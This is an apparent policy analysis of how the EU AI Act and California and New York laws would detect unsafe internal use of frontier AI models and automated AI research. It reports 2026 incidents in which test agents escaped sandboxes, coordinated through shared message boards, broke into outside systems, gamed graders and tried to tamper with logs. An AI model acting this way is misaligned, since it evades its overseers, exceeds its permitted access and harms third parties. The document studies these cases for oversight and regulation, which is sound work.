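California's SB 53 avoids most of these problems because its duties do not depend on a model being placed on the market. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run. New York's amended law uses the same threshold, but Kwon and Casper note that its geographic scope is limited to the state. An internal model would need some connection with New York, such as employees who use it in an office there.

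The main duties on internal use apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This limit spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a company that releases nothing may earn nothing and so fall below it. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train a model above the compute threshold, use it to automate its research and never have to send California an internal-use summary. A laboratory owned by a large technology company would not be exempt, because its parent's revenue would count.

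### Frontier models below the compute threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post dated 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and noted that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

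These models may therefore not be frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, but that status does not bring its other models under the law. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, the summaries concern catastrophic risk from internal use of "its frontier models", and the definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models. If Anthropic's researchers gave a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations unrestricted access to the company's computers, SB 53 would not by its own terms require Anthropic to tell Cal OES about the risk.

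The way California counts operations narrows this gap a little. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The law probably does not apply if the developer trains a new, smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability, but the operations used to train the larger model were not part of the smaller one's training. Kaplan's statement does not establish whether each Claude model would be covered under this rule.

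A developer can also voluntarily bring smaller models under the laws. If it promises in its published framework to assess every model before staff use it, the attorney general could argue that skipping the assessment for a small model breaks the duty to comply with the framework. A developer could avoid this by limiting its promises to models above the threshold.

The AI Act is better designed on this point. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the California and New York laws. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, and can also place a model below it in the systemic-risk category because of the model's capabilities, number of users or access to tools. Some of the models Kaplan describes may therefore count as systemic-risk models under EU law but fall outside the two state laws, although he does not say how many used more than 10^25 operations.

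The AI Office is also more likely to know which models qualify, because providers have to notify it. Kwon and Casper found no registration system in California that would identify the developers its law covers. New York's disclosure statements will identify the developers its law covers but need not list their internal models. If outside estimates of training compute are as unreliable as Kaplan indicates, officials in either state would have to ask a developer which of its models qualify.

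From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It could propose a lower threshold or a test based on what a model can do, but only the legislature can adopt either. Until it does, improvements in training efficiency will let developers build more capable models without crossing the current threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 8 × 10^25 in 2027, and a successor that was just as dangerous could fall outside the law.

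## What would alert a regulator: the incidents of 2026

An authority needs a reason to question a particular company at a particular time, and internal use rarely gives outsiders one. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and some OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. These incidents show who notices unsafe internal use first and how long it takes for an authority to find out.

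They test California's arrangement more fully than the EU's, because the AI Office gained its powers only after the most serious attack was over.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

OpenAI published the fullest account of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, in a technical report on 26 August. The attackers were AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws.

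The first signs came during ordinary training. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a request for it in an internal store of software packages. Other agents found the request and began leaving their own messages there. By 26 May, some agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the activity continued through June.

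On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board and moving around the network during a test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system with tighter restrictions. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and on 7 July it resumed its cybersecurity tests.

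According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. A law can require a company to report what it knows, but the people who would decide whether to notify a regulator may not know what their colleagues have seen.

### The attack and its disclosure

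Agents had regained internet access by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI learned partly by luck that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July its monitoring raised an alert because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was the culprit.

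That was on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. On 28 July it added that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Outsiders would normally never see a model of this kind.

On 31 July, a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only on 20 July, so the AI Office can have had little more than a day's notice of that attack before the public learned of it.

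There is no public sign that California had notice before 21 July. The state later said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI could have told Cal OES voluntarily, but reports to the agency are confidential, so outsiders would not necessarily know.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access | No known notice | No known notice |
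| 27 June | On-call staff knew of the alert and let the test continue | No known notice | No known notice |
| 5 July | Responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal system | No known notice | No known notice |
| 11–13 July | Did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | No known notice | No known notice |
| 16 July | Learned of the attack, but not of its own role | Could read Hugging Face's announcement | Could read Hugging Face's announcement |
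| 20–21 July | Identified its agents as the attackers and told the public | Heard from OpenAI shortly before the public | Could read OpenAI's announcement |
| August | Described the signs from May and June in public | Could read the description | Could read the description |

Eight weeks passed between the first observation by OpenAI's staff and the company's announcement. For nearly all of that time, neither authority appears to have had anything to act on.

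### What the August investigations added

OpenAI first described the events of May publicly at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and its technical report provided the remaining details. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

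METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation in late August, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the grading program accept the cheated answers, and some tried to tamper with logs.

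An authority that investigates internal use months later will depend heavily on logs. If models can alter those logs, even a company that hands over everything it has may give an inaccurate account. The investigators found attempts to alter logs in an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed, so outside access added important facts, though it did not provide the first warning.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of the report as reproduced by beSpacific (2026). They concentrated on the week beginning 7 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident, so they had much less to say about why nobody stopped the agents in May or June. A regulator could have chosen its own dates and asked for the messages between the on-call staff and their managers.

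Before these two reports appeared, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. METR and Redwood's work only partly addresses this complaint, because they relied on records that OpenAI held.

### Which incidents companies must report in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to:

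- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every item on the list is a harm that has already happened, so a model that escapes its sandbox but does no damage has not caused a serious incident. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. For example, "serious harm to property" could mean only physical damage, or it could include the cost of rebuilding a company's servers.

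The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

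The signs OpenAI saw in May were almost certainly not a serious incident under the Act, because nobody had been harmed. On 26 May, some agents used Hugging Face users' access tokens, which other people had carelessly left on the internet, to create a repository on the site. This was unauthorised access to someone else's account, but on a small scale, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it to the July attack.

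The discovery of 5 July is a harder case, because OpenAI's models had taken control of an internal system, which could reasonably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. If it did, OpenAI had until 10 July to report it, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. This is the closest the EU's rules came to giving the AI Office a useful warning.

A report on 10 July might not have changed much. The AI Office could not yet demand further information, and it would have had one day to understand a problem that OpenAI's responders had misjudged even with full access to the system. Still, an official could have phoned to ask why the tests had resumed and whether the agents could still communicate with each other.

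The attack on Hugging Face fits the code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much more clearly. Whether the Act itself required a report is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it did, but Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because of the exclusion for testing before release. MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and lawyers think this exclusion may need updating.

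OpenAI notified the AI Office despite the legal uncertainty, but a less cooperative company could have relied on the exclusion and said nothing. To make reporting easier, the Commission states in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

### Which incidents companies must report in California

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

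- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

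Only the last of these applies even if no one has been harmed. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, since developers often test whether a model will deceive them and would otherwise have to report every positive result.

The signs from May would probably not be reportable in California, where losing control of a model without deception must be reported only if somebody dies or is injured. Agents got round OpenAI's network controls, but they left readable notes in a shared system, and OpenAI's account does not suggest that they were trying to mislead its staff.

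The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage close to the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The best argument for a mandatory report would be that the agents tried to fool the grading program and tamper with logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so a lawyer could argue that it was not meant to elicit deception of the developer. But the lawyer would also have to show that the model was above SB 53's computing threshold and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The state's view that the attack fell below the reporting threshold is therefore plausible.

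The internal-use summary might have given California an earlier signal. If OpenAI reports by calendar quarter, it would have been preparing its April to June summary within days of the 27 June alert. But the summary only has to cover assessments of catastrophic risk, and someone would have had to include the message board in one. That seems unlikely because the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board.

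New York's shorter reporting deadline will make no difference to an event that falls outside the definition.

### The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its test records showed break-ins affecting three organisations. As with OpenAI, the company told the Commission before it told the public, and there is no public sign that California had advance notice.

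The code's serious cybersecurity breach category could also cover these break-ins, depending on how much damage they did. None is known to have caused the deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage that would make an incident reportable in California. The deception category would apply only if the models had also misled Anthropic in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident cannot help regulators learn of one the company has not noticed. During the seven months before its staff found the fourth incident, Anthropic could have given an honest but wrong answer if an official had asked about past break-ins.

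However, one company's disclosure can give an authority a reason to question others. Sabin reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Once OpenAI had shown that a sandbox could fail in this way, the AI Office had good grounds to ask every leading developer whether it had checked its own records, even without a separate alert about each one.

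### The German wiki and RubyGems

Outside researchers revealed two other OpenAI incidents. On 4 September they reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone could edit. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) describes how the agents left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging answers to test questions and advice on escaping their restrictions. The takeover lasted about two months in the spring.

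OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) criticised the company's silence in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, rather than as a security incident.

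The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of messages from agents does not fit neatly into any category in the EU's code, because nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. It is also unclear whether California would require a report. Yet messages in which agents taught each other how to escape would have been an excellent warning of what happened in July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Asked about the incident on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report." The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) both took this to mean a report on the wiki incident.

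But on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Regnier did not identify the incident in the words AFP quotes, so he may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face. The Commission also did not disclose when it received the report he meant, so even if that report concerned the wiki, it is poor evidence that the AI Office knew about the incident before the researchers published their findings.

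The other case involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September, security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. California does not appear to have received one either. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing serious to report. Even if the researchers are right, the agents made an attempt that may have done no damage, which would probably not count as a reportable incident under either the Act or California's law.

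Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the EU duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious incidents. This would be an understandable way to avoid flooding officials with minor events, but it lets the company decide which events are minor. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed more cases of misalignment and introduced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The framework should help if staff use it, but OpenAI can change it without asking a regulator.

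The wiki and RubyGems incidents also show that outsiders can sometimes detect unsafe internal use without the company's help. Escaping agents leave messages, accounts and download requests on other people's computers. An authority could employ researchers to look for these traces, or ask website operators and security firms to report anything suspicious. These methods would not reveal a model that sabotaged safety research or sped up AI development entirely within the company's network.

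### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office began using its new powers cautiously. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 31 July, officials had said they might follow up more formally on what the two companies had told them.

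In its October requests to the two companies, the Commission asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. An attack on a European organisation would help the AI Office justify an evaluation of systemic risk at EU level.

The Commission also sent requests to other leading developers. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, reported by Constantin, Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These are sensible subjects for detecting unsafe internal use. Answers about monitoring, for example, could show whether a company's on-call staff must report an escape to anyone senior. By asking several developers the same questions, the AI Office might also find a weakness at a company that had reported no incident.

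In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Formal proceedings would be the first clear sign that the Commission was prepared to enforce the Act against conduct before a model's release, though they would concern incidents that the companies had disclosed in July.

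The Commission has not published the replies, which may contain facts unknown to the public, including other incidents. The requests were a response to a known problem, and their value for discovering unknown ones is still unproven.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State attorneys general reacted sooner than the AI Office, using powers that do not depend on an incident report. According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in the week of 24 August. California's attorney general was investigating by early September and served a subpoena at the end of that month.

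California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

That allegation does not depend on SB 53, which sets no minimum standard for safeguards. General laws on negligence or unfair business practices are a more natural basis for a claim that the safeguards were inadequate. To use SB 53 against OpenAI, the attorney general would have to show, for instance, that the company had promised in its framework to stop a test after an escape and then let the test continue. A missing incident report would not be enough, because the state itself takes the view that the attack was not reportable.

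The events of May and June are important to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, meaning that OpenAI should have expected its agents to escape and attack someone. OpenAI's own technical report provides much of the known evidence, since it records what a team saw in May, what the on-call staff decided on 27 June and when the tests resumed. The state could read all of this a month before it served its subpoena, and it may since have obtained internal messages that OpenAI has not published.

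This could discourage other developers from publishing such detailed reports. A lawyer who has read the complaint might advise a client to describe the repairs and leave out the alerts that staff ignored. The attorney general could still subpoena the records, but only if the shorter report made him suspicious.

### Who discovered the incidents

There is no public evidence that the AI Office or California discovered any of these incidents before the companies or outside researchers did. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records. Independent researchers exposed the takeover of the wiki and the activity on RubyGems.

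The wiki and RubyGems incidents are particularly relevant because OpenAI had not told the public about them, and people without any legal powers found them first. Both took place in the spring, when the AI Office could not yet demand documents or test models. The Office had held those powers for only about five weeks when the researchers published their findings about the wiki. Its failure to find the two incidents, or to prevent the July attack, therefore does not prove that its powers do not work.

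The lack of warning is harder to excuse in California, because SB 53 was in force throughout. The law's reporting duty produced no known warning before the attack, and the state interprets the law as not requiring a report afterwards. The main fault is the law's definition of a reportable incident, which leaves out most escapes and near misses, so even a fully attentive Cal OES could have received no reports.

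## Whether documents and model tests could reveal fast automated research

Unlike a break-in, automated AI research spreads gradually through a company as staff hand over one task after another, and it can continue for months without hurting anyone or breaking a rule. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York prohibit it, and it is not in itself a serious incident or a critical safety incident. To detect it, an official has to find out how much of the research AI does, who checks the work and how fast the results are improving, and then compare the answers with those from a few months earlier.

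Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the handover of research to AI agents into three parts: the research work, the review of that work, and the decisions about what to study and which models to train or release. Based on public evidence, they think companies are close to handing over the research work and are quickly handing over review, while people still make the major decisions.

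An authority that looked only for complete automation of research would notice the speed-up too late. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk assessment, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

### What a model test can show

An evaluation under Article 92 could show what a model can do. For example, evaluators could ask it to make a small model train faster and compare its work with that of skilled engineers. If the Commission obtained the same access as employees, evaluators could use the company's own research tools. They could also instruct the model to sabotage an experiment and count how often the company's monitoring caught the sabotage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this sabotage test as one of 14 measures of automated research and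 its effects.

A company may have a model that could run most of its experiments but lack the computing power to do so. Another may do a lot of research with a weaker model by running thousands of copies. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Evaluators who tested a few dozen copies for two weeks could not reproduce what an operation of that size achieves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

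Tests also stop being informative as models improve. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later, so the test could no longer show further progress. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as vague goals, long projects and coordination with other people. Kinniment and colleagues already found public models hard to measure, and the AI Office would be testing stronger ones.

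To measure the speed of research, evaluators would need to test several successive models in the same way and know when the company finished each one.

### What company records can show

Computing power is probably the most useful thing to ask about. A company that hands its experiments to AI needs computing power to run that AI, so Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing power towards models used inside the company. They also suggest tracking how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of people. Both figures come from bills and usage logs, which are harder to distort than opinions. Neither is conclusive, since a company may also spend more on chips to train a larger model.

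Staff numbers are a poorer guide, because when a company automates its research, its number of researchers could rise until automation is nearly complete. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable while a few steps still depend on them.

Other records would show how people supervise AI agents. A list of permissions would show what the agents may do without asking anyone. Records of major decisions, such as starting a large training run, could show whether a person chose between real alternatives or just signed what an AI had drafted. Researchers may understate AI's part in these records to protect their reputations, however. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies plant flaws in their agents' work, such as code with a hidden back door, and report how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. Human reviewers see very little of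 the work. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the repair. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

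The table shows which legal route could produce each kind of record.

| Record | What it would reveal | Article 91 request | Article 92 evaluation | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI leads, by type of work | How much of the research AI does | Yes, if the company measures it | No | Possible |
| Computing power by purpose, month by month | Whether AI agents are using a growing share | Yes | In part, through access to the hosting infrastructure | Unlikely |
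| Dated test scores, including those of unreleased models | How fast results are improving | Yes | In part, for models that evaluators can test | Possible |
| AI agents' permissions and the decisions reserved for people | What AI can do without approval | Yes | Permissions only | Possible |
| Results of planted-flaw tests and response times | Whether supervision works | Yes, if the company measures them | Evaluators could test the monitoring software, but not the staff | Possible |
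| Staff numbers, use of time and surveys | How people's work has changed | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Minutes and approvals of major decisions | Who is really deciding | Yes, if the company finds them | No | Unlikely |

The entries for Article 91 assume that the AI Act covers either the model or one that the research affects. They also depend on what the company records. Chan and colleagues find that companies would need new systems to sort computing power by purpose or to trace which errors came from AI. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information but does not clearly let it order a company to start measuring something. A developer that had never tracked AI's share of its research could truthfully reply that it did not know.

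An internal-use summary could include most of these facts, but only if the company had considered them in an assessment of catastrophic risk. "Possible" in the table means that an assessment of the risk of losing control of a model might well mention these facts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's November proposals include a duty for developers to report how far they have automated their research. Until the legislature adopts that duty, the attorney general could subpoena the records, but he would have to think to ask for them.

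Chan and colleagues recommend that governments confidentially collect some of the more sensitive measures, such as the distribution of computing power and AI's part in major decisions, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets and could reveal that the industry was speeding up. But they would be little use for detection, because one company could speed up sharply without changing the total much.

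### Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's steady pace

Anthropic has published the best-known estimate of how much research AI does. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget, 17 September 2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used the company's own models to rate how involved AI was in its work. The six-level scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy and was taken from researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. At the second-highest level, "AI leads", AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. At the level below, "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close direction.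 More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at one of these two levels, and the company found no part of the work it measured to be fully autonomous.

At least 64% of the work was therefore only one level below "AI leads". If engineers began giving one broad instruction instead of five narrow ones, much of this work could move up to that level at once, even if the research went no faster. The raters are also a weakness, because models that judge the work of closely related models may share their blind spots. An authority could ask for a sample of the tasks and have people rate them again.

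A company-wide average also doesn't show where the automation is. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI may already lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most of the others. Suppose AI agents do all the work on training data for the next model and almost none elsewhere. The average could still be 26%, but a misaligned agent would have far more opportunity to corrupt the next model than if the same amount of AI-led work were spread across the company. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want separate figures for each type of task, with a warning for any type in which AI leads every task.

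In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

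Anthropic's 26% does not contradict Google DeepMind's index, because the 26% describes who did the work and the index describes how fast the results improved. Even the two companies' figures on human involvement are hard to compare. A task at Anthropic can still count as AI-led when an engineer corrects the agent's course halfway through, while a similar correction at Google DeepMind might put the resulting code change among the 88% that a person had steered.

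Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of models finished after the October report, or using the term more loosely than its writers would have. One of the two statements may also have given the wrong impression.

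The public cannot tell which explanation is right, but the AI Office could find out quite easily. It could ask Google for the monthly values of the index, including those for unreleased models, and for the analysis behind the explanation of Argon's score. The Commission could fine Google for a misleading answer. California's ban on misleading statements is less helpful because it covers statements about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its framework, and a remark about the pace of research may involve neither.

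### From faster work to faster progress

Even accurate records of how much work AI does would not directly show how fast research is progressing. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), yet the company estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two.

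Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, ten spent writing code and ten on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 11 weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast unless the other work also took less time. Researchers might also use the faster coding to try many more ideas, most of them poor. Thomas Kwa similarly argues that eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

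Estimates differ widely on how much more productive staff must become before overall progress doubles. Anthropic estimated that staff would have to gain roughly ten times more from AI than it had observed, which would be about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises this estimate and guesses that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. An official who obtained a genuine figure of four could therefore conclude either that the company was very far from doubling its pace or that it was nearly there.

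Measuring results directly avoids this conversion but leaves the cause uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. So people can speed up progress by finding a better method, even if AI does little of the research. The measured speed-up also depends on the starting point. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that began in March 2024, so any speed-up it measured was in addition to the one Epoch AI had found.

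The companies' chief scientists have suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss after OpenAI had published its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

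An authority could easily request a series of loss figures and compare them over time. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If a company's AI agents mainly improved reinforcement learning, its models could become much better researchers while the loss barely changed.

### What METR needed to see

METR's autumn study of Anthropic is the best available test of whether outsiders can recognise a speed-up from company records. Mowshowitz quotes its list of what Anthropic supplied:

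- measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning
- the computing power used for training in each area
- test scores of internal models
- analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work
- forecasts for a future model
- interviews with staff

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds employee surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied largely on documents and conversations to conclude that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Office could demand nearly all of those documents under Article 91, but it could not compel the conversations.

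Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. That argument is very hard to sustain once records of unreleased internal models are included. An authority that tested models only after release would have seen the weaker evidence from public models.

The evidence still left room for disagreement. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although Anthropic had told investors only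 that it might soon do so.

Brinsa relates that METR also calculated, from figures in Anthropic's private risk report, that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. An official with those figures would have seen how close the pace was to double, which the wording of the public report obscured.

The AI Office might get this evidence most quickly by asking Anthropic for the unredacted study. Anthropic's agreement with METR on redactions does not bind the Commission, which could demand the removed material but would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Office could also request other records by name, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic has its own tests of AI research ability and monitors itself for signs of acceleration.

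A company would also find it harder to narrow a legal demand. METR had planned to verify how much of Anthropic's computing power went to safety, but that check was dropped midway through the study, according to Pistillo and colleagues. That share matters because a company that doubles its pace is in a more dangerous position if its safety research stands still than if that research speeds up too.

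### The scientific panel's October meeting

The AI Office has advisers who understand these measurements. On 9 October 2026 the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. The agenda also included recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models are doing, according to the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen announced the first requests for information at this meeting.

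Several of the panel's members have worked on this problem. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the paper with 14 measures, and Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix helped write *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Hjalmar Wijk contributed to METR's study of Anthropic, which was still under way in October. They could tell the AI Office which records to request and which figures are easy to misread. However, an expert who has seen a company's secrets under a confidentiality agreement cannot freely repeat them to the panel, so Wijk's knowledge of the redacted evidence may help the Office only indirectly.

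The meeting shows that the Commission was taking automated research seriously before METR published its results. There is no public sign that the panel issued an alert afterwards. A general worry about the pace of research might not be concrete enough to justify one. The panel would have a better case if it could name a company whose research had sped up while its supervision had not, but it would need the AI Office to obtain that information.

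### A model that takes over the experiments

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer in San Francisco gives its researchers a new model that it does not plan to release. The company trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and sells an older model in the EU. In the first week, the new model runs 10% of the company's experiments. By the end of April, it runs 70% and proposes most of them. AI agents now use a third of the company's research computing power, up from 5% in February. Researchers approve the model's plans in batches and read one result in fifty, and test scores are rising 1.8 times as fast as before. No model has escaped the company's control, and the company has kept every promise in its framework.

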